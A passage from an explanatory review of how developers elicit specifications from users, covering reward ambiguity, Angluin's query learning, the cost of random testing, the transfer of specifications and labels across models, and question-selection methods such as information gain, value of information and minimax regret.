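Skalse and colleagues prove a general and more severe version of this. It applies to any data that depend only on how good each choice is on average, which includes demonstrations by a person who chooses well. A reward function that fits such data perfectly can assign any average value to choices whose outcomes have different chances in training and in use, so no guarantee is possible, however many bookings the program has seen. The proof requires rewards that depend on the outcome of a choice, such as a cold evening. If rewards depend only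 on the situation and the choice, this particular ambiguity disappears.

The program could avoid the problem by asking the organiser whether she prefers a warm hall or a cold one. But comparing outcomes gives only a ranking. She ranks the warm hall first, the school second and the cold hall last, and would do so even if the school were worth 6 instead of 4. Since the hall is worth 5 on average in winter, the ranking doesn't show which room to book. Skalse and colleagues identify error-free comparisons as insufficient for this reason when outcomes depend on chance. If a person sometimes picks the worse option, and does so more often when the two are close in value, the learner can infer the sizes of the gaps from her mistakes. But it needs many repeated comparisons and an accurate model of how she makes mistakes. It would be simpler to ask whether she prefers the school for certain or the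 hall with an even chance of heating.

The bookings and the ranking together settle the summer case. Her bookings show that she prefers an even chance of a warm hall to the school, and her ranking shows that she prefers a warm hall to a cold one. She must therefore also prefer a 90% chance of a warm hall to the school. Skalse and colleagues prove that if two sources each resolve something the other leaves open, combining them always leaves less ambiguity than using either alone.

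These results are more optimistic than an interview would justify because they assume unlimited data and a person who produces it exactly as the learner's model describes. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations rarely match such a model. They also note that practical algorithms may not find the best behaviour, in which case the ranking of the worse options also matters.

### The minimally adequate teacher

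In practice only the user can tell whether a proposed rule matches her task. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) distinguishes several kinds of question that a learner might ask the user. In a membership query, the learner asks about a single case. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a whole rule and asks whether it is exactly right. If it isn't, the user must supply a counterexample, meaning a case that the rule gets wrong.

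Angluin gives the example of a learner that has to work out which poker hands beat which. In a membership query, the learner shows the teacher two hands and asks whether the first one wins. In an equivalence query, the learner might propose that a hand wins whenever it contains two or three cards of equal value. A teacher who knows poker would say no and give a counterexample, such as a pair of twos against a pair of jacks. Angluin calls a teacher who can answer both kinds of question "minimally adequate". When such a teacher says yes to a proposed rule, the learner knows that the rule has zero error.

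Counterexamples can greatly reduce the number of questions a learner has to ask. Angluin considers rules that accept a case if it meets any one of m conditions, where each condition requires certain features to be present. If there are n possible features, one algorithm learns every such rule with at most m + 1 equivalence queries, which ask whether a proposed rule is correct, and mn membership queries, which ask whether the rule accepts a single case. With 21 conditions and 40 features, that is at most 22 equivalence queries and 840 membership queries. If the teacher rejects wrong proposals without giving counterexamples, any method needs more than a million queries for some of these rules.

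People can often play the first half of this role. The organiser, for example, can judge one address at a glance. There are exceptions, such as Angluin's example of X-rays of possible tumours, where a program may be unable to generate a convincing image with the features its query requires.

The second half is much harder. To approve a filter, the organiser would have to know that it matches her decision on every address that might arrive. But she has no list of her decisions to compare it with, and she discovers most of them only when she sees the address. The filter may also be a long pattern of symbols or a table of numerical weights, which she can't read. Angluin accepts that it may be unreasonable to expect a domain expert to answer equivalence queries correctly.

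People may misjudge a specification even when it is written in precise notation and they are trained to read it. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023) reports tests of how well people understand rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what a system must always, never or eventually do. Experts in formal methods and people with no earlier training in them judged whether a system that obeyed the rules would behave as it should. The results suggest that such rules are not inherently understandable to people, and that the experts were overconfident about how easy they are to interpret. The tests covered only one formal language. A summary in plain English would be easier to read, but a reader who approves it can still overlook something it omits.

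### The cost of testing

Angluin proposes random testing as a substitute for equivalence queries. The developer draws cases at random from those the model will handle, and the user judges each one. If her judgment differs from the model's output on a case, that case serves as the counterexample. If the two match on every case, the developer accepts the model, with a known risk that it is wrong.

If the model is wrong about a share ε of cases or more, each random case exposes it with a probability of at least ε. The chance that it gets through q cases without a disagreement is therefore at most (1 − ε)^q. To rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence, q must be large enough that 0.99^q is no more than 0.05. The smallest such number is 299. In general the number is close to 3/ε, so a tolerance ten times stricter takes about ten times as many judgements. At five seconds per judgement,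 the time adds up as follows:

| Error rate to rule out | Judgements without a disagreement | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | 29 | 2.4 minutes |
| Above 1% | 299 | 25 minutes |
| Above 0.1% | 2,995 | 4 hours 10 minutes |

Testing can thus take far longer than elicitation. A developer may need only seven labels to find a cutoff, but about 300 labels on random cases to check it without assuming that there is a single cutoff. Most of those labels are needed to confirm that a good model is good, since a filter that misclassifies 12% of addresses will produce a disagreement after eight or nine cases on average.

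A good model may also fail the test. A filter with an error rate of 0.5% is well within a 1% tolerance, but has only a 22% chance of producing no disagreements in 299 cases. If the developer decides in advance to allow one disagreement, he needs 473 judgements for the same confidence. If the user misjudges one address in a hundred, even a perfect filter has only a 5% chance of producing no disagreements in 299 cases, so the developer has to ask her to recheck each disagreement before he counts it as the filter's error.

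When a test reveals an error, the developer corrects the specification and tests the new model on fresh cases. Each new attempt is another chance for a bad model to pass, so Angluin keeps the total risk within its limit by making each round of testing longer than the one before. For a 1% error rate and a total risk of 5%, the first three rounds take about 370, 440 and 510 judgements.

Even a test with no errors is weak evidence about rare cases. If one sign-up in 500 has a plus sign in the address, there is a 55% chance that none of the 299 test addresses has one. A filter that rejects all such addresses is wrong about only 0.2% of sign-ups, so it is adequate at a tolerance of 1%, but it shuts out every singer whose address has a plus sign. To prevent this, an organiser has to set a separate tolerance for these addresses and test them separately, which is possible only if somebody has thought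 of them.

The same arithmetic limits what Li and colleagues' tests can show about an individual user. Participants in their trial judged 16 news articles, 28 moral scenarios or 54 email addresses, depending on the task. Even if these items had been sampled at random from real use, perfect agreement on 16 articles would have ruled out only error rates above 17%, and perfect agreement on 54 addresses only those above 5.4%. Researchers can use the trial's averages to rank procedures, but not to establish that any one participant's specification was adequate.

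## Does one specification serve every learner?

A specification that is adequate for one learner can mislead another. The false entry that taught ridge regression the accompanist's correct rate of £30 would teach ordinary least squares a rate of £60, whereas the true entry for a ten-hour job works for both. Developers have reason to want specifications that work for more than one learner, because they replace models more often than users change their minds. If the choir's organiser has spent ten minutes answering questions about email addresses, she won't want to answer them again when the developer switches to a newer model.

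### The same answers, read by different models

Li and colleagues tested this by giving the transcripts of their GPT-4 interviews to GPT-4o, a later model, and comparing its predictions with GPT-4's. The results for news articles and moral scenarios followed the same pattern, and the open-ended interviews about articles still beat every baseline by a statistically significant margin. GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4 on email addresses.

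Li and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o being more easily misled by mistaken answers. In their example, a participant said an address did not need at least one full stop after the @ sign, but later accepted user@domain.edu. GPT-4 correctly predicted this from the transcript, while GPT-4o predicted a rejection.

The participant's answer may not have been a mistake. Strictly, "no" means that a full stop is optional, which is consistent with accepting an address that has one. GPT-4o seems to have treated it as a ban on full stops. If so, the transcript was ambiguous, and it worked with GPT-4 only because GPT-4 happened to interpret it correctly.

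In a second swap, which went more smoothly, Li and colleagues used three kinds of specification for news articles: answers to questions from Mixtral, a language model with publicly available weights; answers to questions from GPT-4; and descriptions that participants wrote unaided. They gave each kind to both models, and Mixtral performed comparably to GPT-4 both at asking questions and at interpreting the specifications.

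News preferences are probably an easy case, though. A reader who learns that somebody likes science and dislikes finance can predict most of that person's choices, and a slight misreading changes few of the predictions. With email addresses, one misread word can reverse the verdict on every address with a full stop in its domain. Only 19 to 26 people took part in each arm of the email trial, so the size of GPT-4o's disadvantage is uncertain.

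### Four models and 189 formal specifications

Small misreadings matter even more when the learner has to produce a formal rule. In *Eliciting Specifications*, Allaham and colleagues at Emergence AI used 189 programming problems from Verina, a benchmark for the formal language Lean. For each problem, a model had to write a precondition, which states what inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which states what counts as a correct output. Both had to compile, meaning Lean accepts them as well formed, and pass Verina's checks of soundness and completeness. A postcondition is sound if it rules out wrong outputs, and complete if it allows all the right ones.

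In the baseline condition, the model worked directly from the problem description. In the other conditions, an elicitation agent first asked up to three or up to ten questions and then rewrote the description. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, always played both the agent and the developer who answered its questions. The simulated developer could see the reference solution and the test inputs, but could reply only in plain language, in at most three sentences. The agent asked about 2.6 questions on average under the lower limit and about 7 under the higher one.

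Four models took turns at writing the Lean. The table gives the share of problems each one solved, with the 95% interval for the change from its baseline, in percentage points:

| Model writing the Lean | Description only | Up to 3 questions | Up to 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 59.3% | 65.6% (0.0 to +12.7) | 65.6% (0.0 to +12.7) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8% | 64.6% (−0.5 to +10.1) | 64.6% (−1.1 to +10.6) |
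| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5% | 64.0% (−5.8 to +6.9) | 60.3% (−10.6 to +4.2) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.3% | 57.7% (−10.1 to +4.8) | 56.1% (−12.2 to +3.7) |

The changes range from a gain of 6.3 points with GPT-5.6 to a loss of 4.2 points with Sonnet 4.6. Every interval reaches or crosses zero, and none of the eight changes is significant at the 5% level. The GPT-5.6 results come closest, with p-values of 0.065 and 0.073.

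These totals combine gains and losses on individual problems. With up to ten questions, Sonnet 4.6 solved 26 problems that it had failed at baseline and failed 34 that it had solved. Part of this change is chance, because Allaham and colleagues generated one answer per problem in each condition, and a model that tries the same problems twice will not solve exactly the same ones. Their intervals do not include this variation, so the uncertainty is larger than the table shows.

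Most of the losses were in postconditions. After up to ten questions, 19 fewer of Sonnet 4.6's postconditions passed the soundness checks and 15 fewer passed the completeness checks. For Sonnet 5, the drops were 6 and 11 at the same limit. With GPT-5.6 and Gemini, slightly more postconditions passed than before.

Some of Sonnet 4.6's losses were probably failures to write valid Lean. At baseline, 162 of its specifications compiled, but only 145 did after up to ten questions. Among those that compiled, the share that passed all the checks rose from 70% to 73%. The questions may have given the model useful information that it couldn't always express in Lean. The evidence for this is weak, because the specifications that stopped compiling may have been for harder problems, and leaving those out would raise the share anyway.

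A clarifying question helped on one problem, which was to compute the average of two whole numbers, rounded down. Working from the description, GPT-5.6 wrote a postcondition that only required the result to be close to the average, so it allowed 1 as the average of 1 and 0. The elicitation agent asked whether the result should fall within a range or equal one exact value. The simulated developer specified exact integer division, and GPT-5.6's next postcondition passed every check.

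Other gains came from wording that the checker could evaluate. Verina sometimes returns "unknown" when it can't decide whether a condition holds, and Allaham and colleagues count this as a failure. For the longest common prefix of two strings, Gemini's first postcondition required that the result be a prefix of both strings and that no common prefix be longer. No check found an error, but six of the sixteen postcondition checks returned "unknown". The agent then asked the simulated developer, "How many conjuncts should the postcondition have, and what is each one?" The reply listed five clauses, and a postcondition built from them passed all sixteen checks. A developer without a finished Lean solution could hardly have answered that question.

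Extra detail also did harm. In a filtering problem, GPT-5.6's baseline postcondition specified exactly which elements to keep. After the questions, the model replaced it with looser clauses about membership and order that allowed wrong outputs.

The table doesn't establish that GPT-5.6 makes better use of a clarified specification than Sonnet 4.6 does, because Allaham and colleagues ran a new dialogue for each pairing. Each of the four models therefore worked from a different set of rewritten descriptions, and a difference between two rows could come from the dialogue, the rewriting or the translation into Lean. Allaham and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving the same saved texts to several models.

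The study also didn't compare its way of choosing questions with any other, and it used a simulated developer instead of a person. The simulated developer had the reference solution, so it was probably more precise and consistent than a real one would be. The results are still a useful warning that an accurate answer can be lost between the interview and the finished model.

### Labels chosen for one model and used by another

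Almost any learner can use labels, which might make them more portable than sentences. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested whether labels are still portable when a model has chosen which cases to label. Their text classifiers were a support vector machine, a convolutional neural network and an LSTM, another type of neural network. They had one model select texts to label, then trained a second model from scratch on the labelled texts. They compared the second model's accuracy with its accuracy when trained on the same number of randomly selected texts.

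Models trained on texts they had selected themselves beat models trained on random texts in 60.9% of comparisons, but only in 37.5% when a different model had selected the texts. In one test on customer reviews, a convolutional network was 70.6% accurate with random texts, 71.7% with its own selection, and 68.2% with texts selected by an LSTM. Most differences were about this small. In a second task, finding names of people, places and organisations in text, selected labels were consistently better than random ones even when a different model had selected them.

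Labels selected for one learner can be insufficient for another. For the rehearsal recordings, the two labels that settled the rule for a learner with only cutoffs left the upper limit open for a learner that also considered bands. Random labels aren't biased towards one learner, so they are safer when the developer doesn't know which model will come next.

Lowell and colleagues worked with models that are now out of date. In *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023), Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues repeated the test with BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three models pretrained on large amounts of text. They tried 72 combinations of dataset, selection method and pair of models. The selected labels were significantly better than random ones in 40 combinations, significantly worse in 17, and about equal in 15. Most of the failures came from the early rounds. When Jelenić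 and colleagues left out the first 500 labels, the selected labels were better in 56 combinations, worse in 5, and about equal in 11.

Jelenić and colleagues conclude that reusing selected labels carries no significant risk, especially with larger datasets. This only partly contradicts the earlier result, because BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA share the same basic architecture and similar pretraining. They differ from one another much less than a support vector machine differs from a neural network. Some benefit was still lost in the transfer: after the first 500 labels, 33 of 36 combinations (92%) beat random selection when the same model selected the labels and learned from them, compared with 78% when the models differed.

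Jelenić and colleagues also looked at why some sets of labels transfer better. Models that would have selected similar cases in a similar order tended to benefit from each other's labels, although the correlation was weak. The selection method affected this similarity more than the choice of models did. Selecting the cases with the most uncertain predictions gave 10 successes and 11 failures in 24 combinations. BADGE, which selects uncertain cases that also differ from one another, gave 20 successes and 2 failures. The researchers suggest that BADGE samples along the whole boundary between the classes, which is roughly the same for all three models, while selecting by uncertainty alone concentrates on areas specific to one model.

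### Handing over a dialogue or a single text

After an interview, the developer can give the learner the whole transcript, as Li and colleagues did, or one text that consolidates the answers, as Allaham and colleagues did. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much the format matters when the information is the same. They took 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems, and split each into small pieces. Fifteen language models then received the original instruction, all the pieces in a single list, or the pieces one at a time in a conversation with a simulated user.

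With the list, the models kept 95.1% of their performance with the original instruction. In conversation, their performance fell by 39% on average. Most of the drop came from inconsistency. For the same instruction, a model's good conversations scored about 50 points higher than its bad ones on a 100-point scale. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, spreading an instruction over two turns was enough to cause the problem.

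The 39% figure doesn't apply directly to interviews. The models in this experiment could attempt an answer at any point, and they often did so before they had all the information, then relied too heavily on those early attempts. The transcripts in Li and colleagues' trial contained only questions and answers, so the learner had no failed attempts to build on. That learner also only had to classify articles, scenarios and addresses, and Laban and colleagues expect classification to suffer less than writing code or text. Another cause they identify could still affect a long interview. The models gave too much weight to the first and last turns, so an answer in the middle might have little influence.

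A further experiment suggests that a consolidated text should replace the dialogue. Laban and colleagues let some conversations run to the end and then restated all the pieces in one final message, so the model had a complete list but could also see everything that came before it. Average scores on four of the tasks were as follows:

| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
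| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| List of pieces only | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Conversation, then the full list | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Conversation only | 50.4 | 59.1 |

Adding the list raised GPT-4o's score by 17.5 points, but the model still scored 14.3 points lower than when it was given the list without the old conversation. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have said, then take the result to a new conversation.

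Their experiment doesn't test that advice fully, because the list contained every piece of the original instruction, whereas a summary written by a model may leave things out or add things. In the longest-common-prefix example from Allaham and colleagues, the agent's text included two claims that had no basis in the dialogue's three questions and answers. The first was that the developer had chosen one form of the rule because it avoids a certain kind of logical statement and is easier to use in proofs. The second was that the developer had not considered whether to specify that the answer is unique. These claims did no damage in this case, but a learner that sees only the summary can't tell an invented preference from a real one.

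Laban and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, the strongest of which were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Work from 2026 suggests that newer models have reduced the problem without removing it:

- *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) covers conversations in which users reveal or change what they want, and reports drops of up to roughly 30% compared with a single complete request. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 also did worse as the changes became more complex.
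- In eight-turn programming conversations with six models, *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) found that 40 to 73% of tasks lost behaviour that had been correct earlier.
- *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) is more encouraging. It examines systems that look up documents before answering, and at least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance. For some types of lookup, consolidating the conversation fully recovered the loss.

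The third paper also separates two causes. Some systems did worse as soon as the question was reworded as a series of clues, even before it was spread over several turns. Others found the right documents but failed to use them as the conversation went on. Consolidation should mainly help with the second problem, because putting a badly worded text in one place doesn't improve its wording.

### What a portable specification would need

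These results suggest using a single text that states each requirement explicitly, backed by labelled cases. *What Prompts Don't Say* found that requirements the organiser leaves out are the most likely to fail when the model changes. The labelled cases help define what the stated requirements mean.

The ambiguous answer about full stops shows how this works. Suppose the organiser says "no" when the developer asks whether an address should contain a full stop after the "at" sign. She may mean that a full stop is optional or that it is forbidden, or she may have misread the question and think it is required. Two labels separate the three possibilities:

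| Her rule | user@domain.edu | admin@example |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop optional | Accept | Accept |
| Full stop forbidden | Reject | Accept |
| Full stop required | Accept | Reject |

If the text contains her answer and both labels, a learner no longer has to guess which rule she meant. The labels would also help a developer who later switches to a small classifier that can't process sentences, although two are far too few to train it.

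The text should also keep the organiser's own answers separate from the interviewer's inferences. Then, if a new model produces odd results, the developer can check whether an answer or an inference caused them.

Finally, the developer needs a way to test each new learner. If the organiser has already judged 299 random addresses, he can reuse her judgements for every model he considers, as long as he never trains on them. Reuse weakens the guarantee somewhat. If he tries five models that are each wrong about 1% of addresses, and their errors are unrelated, there is about a 23% chance that at least one passes.

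None of these studies has shown that written specifications transfer between learners better than labels do. The closest evidence is from Li and colleagues' news trial, where open-ended answers beat labelled articles with both GPT-4 and GPT-4o as the reader. But both models come from the same company and read the labels as text, so the result is little evidence about other kinds of learner. For email addresses, the answer that misled GPT-4o was in words, and a label on user@domain.edu would have prevented the error. The evidence against labels is also narrow, because the problem Lowell and colleagues found was with labels on examples that one model had selected for itself, and their baseline was labels on randomly chosen examples.

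For a fair comparison, researchers would collect a written specification and a set of labels from the same people, allowing equal time for each. They would then give both, unchanged, to several learners and measure how much accuracy varies across learners. The saved texts that Allaham and colleagues propose reusing would provide the written specifications.

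## How does a policy choose its next question, and when does it stop?

The organiser will tolerate only so many questions, whether the developer records sentences or labels, so a policy needs a way to score a question before she answers it. One score, expected information gain, is the average uncertainty an answer will remove. Another, value of information, is the average improvement an answer will bring to the final decision. The two often favour the same question, but a question can remove a lot of uncertainty without improving the decision at all.

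### Expected information gain

The email filter in the earlier example could follow any of eight rules, which differ in whether they accept plus signs, double dots and Cyrillic letters. Suppose the developer considers all eight equally likely. The usual measure of his uncertainty is entropy. For candidates with probabilities p, it is

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

For eight equally likely rules this comes to 3 bits. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer, where p(a) is the probability of answer a:

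gain = entropy now − Σ p(a) × (entropy after answer a)

"Do you accept plus signs?" leaves four rules whichever way the organiser answers. Four equally likely rules have an entropy of 2 bits, down from 3, so the gain is 1 bit. "Do you accept all three kinds of address?" splits the rules seven to one. A yes has probability 1/8 and leaves no uncertainty, while a no has probability 7/8 and leaves seven rules, or log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits. The average remaining entropy is 2.46 bits, so this question gains only 0.54 bits. The developer could also ask whether she accepts plus signs only, double dots only, both or neither. Each of the four answers leaves two rules, or 1 bit, so the gain is 2 bits.

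If the rules are equally likely and the answers are truthful, the gain from a question depends only on how its answers divide the rules. N candidates have an entropy of log₂ N, and an even split among n answers leaves log₂(N/n), so the gain is log₂ n. Kobalczyk and colleagues, who apply this principle to language models, mistakenly give the largest possible gain as proportional to log(N/n), which is the uncertainty that remains. That amount falls as n rises, which contradicts their correct remark that questions with more possible answers can provide more information.

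A question that listed all eight rules would gain the full 3 bits, but the organiser would have to read and compare them all. Kobalczyk and colleagues therefore prefer questions that have few possible answers and divide the candidates evenly. The four-way question combines two yes-or-no questions, and answering it probably takes her about as long as answering both separately.

### Value of information

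Information gain gives every difference between candidates equal weight. Suppose the developer can install a ready-made filter that rejects all three kinds of address, and let having no filter be worth 0 to the organiser. The other payoffs here are also invented. Under seven of the eight rules, the filter blocks enough junk to be worth 10. Under the eighth, which accepts all three kinds, it turns away so many singers that its value is −30.

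If the developer asks nothing, he should install the filter, because its expected value is (7 × 10 − 30)/8 = 5. If he asks whether she accepts all three kinds, he can leave the filter out after a yes and install it after a no. The expected value is then 7/8 × 10 + 1/8 × 0 = 8.75, so the question is worth 3.75.

Asking about plus signs gains nearly twice as much information but is worth nothing. If she answers no, the eighth rule is ruled out and the filter is worth 10. If she answers yes, four rules remain, including the eighth, and the filter is worth (3 × 10 − 30)/4 = 0, the same as no filter. The expected result is still 5. Asking about the colour of the error message gains a full bit if she is equally likely to want red or black, but it is also worth nothing because neither answer affects the choice of filter.

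| Question | Information gain | Expected result | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5 | – |
| All three kinds? | 0.54 bits | 8.75 | 3.75 |
| Plus signs? | 1 bit | 5 | 0 |
| Red or black error message? | 1 bit | 5 | 0 |

In general, the value of a question is the best expected result after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus the best expected result now. It is above zero only if some answer would lead to a better decision than the current one. The two scores agree most closely when every candidate needs a different solution and all wrong solutions are equally bad.

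### Advice on prenatal tests

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, used value of information to advise women on prenatal testing. The two tests in their model could detect chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome, but both increased the risk of miscarriage. Chajewska and colleagues found that the best choice depended heavily on how a woman felt about these outcomes, although some practitioners recommended testing to every woman over 35. Their model had 108 outcomes, far too many to ask about one by one.

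Chajewska and colleagues' method starts from a probability distribution over a woman's utilities, which are numbers from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. They estimated the distribution from the recorded utilities of other women. Each question is a standard gamble, a choice between some outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. If a woman prefers the certain outcome, its utility is above p. After each answer, the algorithm updates the distribution, finds the best recommendation and looks for the question with the highest value of information. They prove that the algorithm need only consider values of p at which two strategies are equally good.

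The questions stop when the expected loss from the current recommendation falls below a threshold. This loss is the gap between what the recommendation is worth to the woman and what her best option would be worth, averaged over all the utilities she might have. Chajewska and colleagues tested the method on the recorded utilities of 51 women, using four fifths of the records to estimate the distribution and the rest to supply the answers:

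| Threshold | Average number of questions | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 2.3–3.9 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.28 |
| Stricter | 5.9–9.0 | 0.001–0.015 | 0.087 |

The ranges cover women of different ages. Most questions were far from the point where the woman would have been indifferent, which makes them easier to answer. But the answers came from stored numbers, so no one could contradict herself. Chajewska and colleagues note that a significant share of people give inconsistent answers to such questions even after training.

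### Looking more than one question ahead

Their algorithm follows a myopic policy, which scores each question as if it were the last. Suppose the choir's developer can ask about only one kind of address at a time. Each of the three questions is worth nothing by itself, so a myopic policy will install the filter without asking any of them. But together, the answers reveal whether the organiser wants the eighth rule. The developer can stop at the first no, so he asks 1 + ½ + ¼ = 1.75 questions on average. If each question reduces the value by 1, this plan is worth 8.75 − 1.75 = 7, compared with 5 for asking nothing.

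*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) makes the same point about AI assistants, for which a question of little immediate value may lead to more useful ones.

Boutilier avoids the problem by treating the whole interview as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard model for choosing a series of actions when the true state of the world is hidden. Here the hidden state is the user's utility function. An action is either a question, which changes only what the system believes, or a final decision, which ends the interview. If P is the system's current belief, its value V(P) is the larger of two quantities:

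- the expected utility of the best decision the system could make now;
- the highest value, over all questions q, of −c(q) + Σ Pr(r) V(Pᵣ).

Here c(q) is the cost of the question, Pr(r) is the probability of response r, and Pᵣ is the belief after that response. The formula leaves out a discount factor that Boutilier applies to later results. Because V appears on both sides, the value of a question includes the value of all the questions it might lead to.

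Boutilier gives an example in which a myopic policy fails. Six outcomes form a ring, and the user loves two neighbouring ones, each worth about 0.95 to her. The other four are worth about 0.05 each. The system doesn't know which pair she loves. It can choose a safe decision worth about 0.75 or one of six risky decisions, each of which leads to one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability.

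Suppose the system asks about one outcome and learns that she loves it. Two pairs are still possible. The risky decision for either pair is worth 0.95 if that pair is right and 0.50 if the other is, or 0.725 on average. The safe decision is worth 0.75, so it remains the best. No single answer can change the decision, so a myopic policy asks nothing. But with truthful answers, the system can find the right pair in 2.7 questions on average. With Boutilier's deduction of 0.02 per question, the questions subtract about 0.05 from the result, while finding the right pair adds 0.20.

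The drawback is the computation it requires. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, Boutilier's program took about three hours to approximate V, after which it could choose each question within a few hundredths of a second. The approximation was also so loose that the program often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. In practice, a myopic policy with a good estimate of value may well do better than a far-sighted one with a poor estimate.

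### Minimax regret

The methods of Chajewska and colleagues and of Boutilier need probabilities for what the user might want. A third approach needs only limits on what she might want. The regret of a decision is how much less it is worth to her than her best option. Its maximum regret is the largest regret consistent with everything she has said so far. The minimax-regret rule chooses the decision with the smallest maximum regret.

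In the filter example, installing the filter has a maximum regret of 30, under the eighth rule, and leaving it out has a maximum regret of 10, under the other seven. Minimising maximum regret therefore means leaving the filter out, while maximising expected value means installing it. The minimax-regret choice would be the same even if the chance of the eighth rule were one in a million.

In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) defend minimax regret against the frequent criticism that it is too cautious. They argue that realistic probabilities for the preferences of a wide class of users are hard to construct, while bounds are much easier to obtain. They also value the guarantee that a low maximum regret provides, because a good average is little help to a user whose own result is bad. They mention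 companies that use elicitation systems for procurement and want a firm limit on how much money they might be missing out on.

Maximum regret can also guide the choice of questions. In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, Wang and Boutilier compared three myopic ways to do this. The first picks the question whose less helpful answer reduces maximum regret the most. In the filter example, where each question covers one kind of address, answering no to the plus-sign question reduces maximum regret from 10 to 0, but answering yes leaves it at 10. The guaranteed improvement is zero, so this method asks nothing. The second method averages the improvements from the two answers equally, and the third weights each improvement by the probability of its answer. Both put the improvement from the plus-sign question at 5, so they would ask it even though its value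 of information is zero.

Wang and Boutilier tested the methods on 40 simulated bidders in an auction with three goods, with utilities again between 0 and 1. The cautious method never asked more than five questions and left an average maximum regret of 0.8. The simple average left 0.18 after 40 questions and did worse than random questions, because it often got stuck on questions whose answers it could already infer. The weighted average brought maximum regret below 0.1 within 20 questions, by which time the actual regret was close to zero.

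The weighted method needs probabilities but uses them only to choose questions, not to make the final decision. A poor prior may waste the user's time, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee. In a test on choosing flights, the simulated travellers' utilities were tightly clustered, yet the method still reduced regret very quickly when it treated all utilities as equally likely.

Boutilier and colleagues found a contrast like the one between information gain and value of information. One of their methods always halves the largest gap between an upper and a lower bound, which reduces uncertainty evenly and gives the best theoretical guarantee. Another concentrates on the utilities that matter to the current best solution and worked much better in practice.

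### Choosing questions by sampling solutions

All of these methods start from a known list of possible decisions. If someone asks a language model for a program, nobody can list all the programs that would fit the request. The developer could simply ask the model for its best question, but *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models choose suboptimal questions in guessing games. Kobalczyk and colleagues suspect that models are better at writing solutions than at judging questions, so their algorithm uses the first ability to make up for the second:

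1. The model writes N different solutions that fit the specification so far.
2. It writes M candidate questions.
3. The model, or an external program, answers each question for each solution.
4. The algorithm scores each question by how evenly the answers divide the solutions, and puts the best one to the user.
5. It adds the user's answer to the specification and starts again.

For example, suppose the model writes 20 email filters. Eleven accept jane+choir@example.com and nine reject it, so asking about this address would gain 0.99 bits. Only four accept a..b@example.com, so asking about it would gain 0.72 bits. All 20 accept jsmith@example.com, so asking about it would gain nothing. The algorithm asks about the address with the plus sign because that question gains the most information.

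The score is −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the share of solutions that give the kth answer. Kobalczyk and colleagues' printed algorithm also has an error here, since it divides the number of solutions giving each answer by the number of different answers instead of by the number of solutions, N. The error doesn't change the ranking of yes-or-no questions, but it would favour questions with many possible answers. If 17 of 20 solutions give the same answer to an open question and the other three each give a different one, the printed formula ranks this question above an even yes-or-no split, although the open question gains 0.85 bits and the even split gains 1.

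Kobalczyk and colleagues first tested the method on a guessing game in which the model had ten yes-or-no questions to identify an animal. After each answer, the model listed ten animals in order of likelihood. It scored 10 if the right one was at the top and 0 if it was missing. The table gives average scores after ten questions for two older OpenAI models, over 15 animals and five runs each:

| How the question was chosen | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o-mini |
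|---|---|---|
| Model writes one question | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| Model writes five and picks one | 5.1 | 6.6 |
| Most even split of 20 sampled animals | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| Same, but weighting animals by the model's own probabilities | 4.1 | 6.0 |

The even-split method did best with both models. Weighting the animals by the model's estimates of their likelihood lowered the method's scores, which supports Kobalczyk and colleagues' decision to treat all compatible solutions as equally likely. The quality of the sample also matters, and asking for "diverse and representative" animals produced a more varied list, especially when the list was short.

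In the second experiment, the model had to write programs for two sets of coding problems, HumanEval and the harder APPS. Some questions proposed a test case and asked whether it was correct. Others gave an input and asked what the program should return. The benchmark's reference program supplied the answers. The table gives the share of generated programs that passed hidden tests after four questions, first with unselected questions and then with the best of five:

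| Problems and type of question | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, yes or no | 70.8% → 85.6% | 79.6% → 81.5% |
| HumanEval, open | 75.9% → 85.0% | 83.5% → 83.8% |
| APPS, yes or no | 62.4% → 71.3% | 62.9% → 75.3% |
| APPS, open | 69.7% → 77.3% | 75.1% → 87.2% |

Kobalczyk and colleagues write that selecting questions helps less with more capable models, but the results are mixed. The advantage fell on HumanEval, from 14.8 points to 1.9 for yes-or-no questions and from 9.1 to 0.3 for open ones, but rose on APPS, from 8.9 to 12.4 for yes-or-no questions and from 7.6 to 12.1 for open ones. In the animal game, the advantage over letting the model pick from five questions fell from 1.1 to 0.2, while the advantage over a single question stayed at 1.3.

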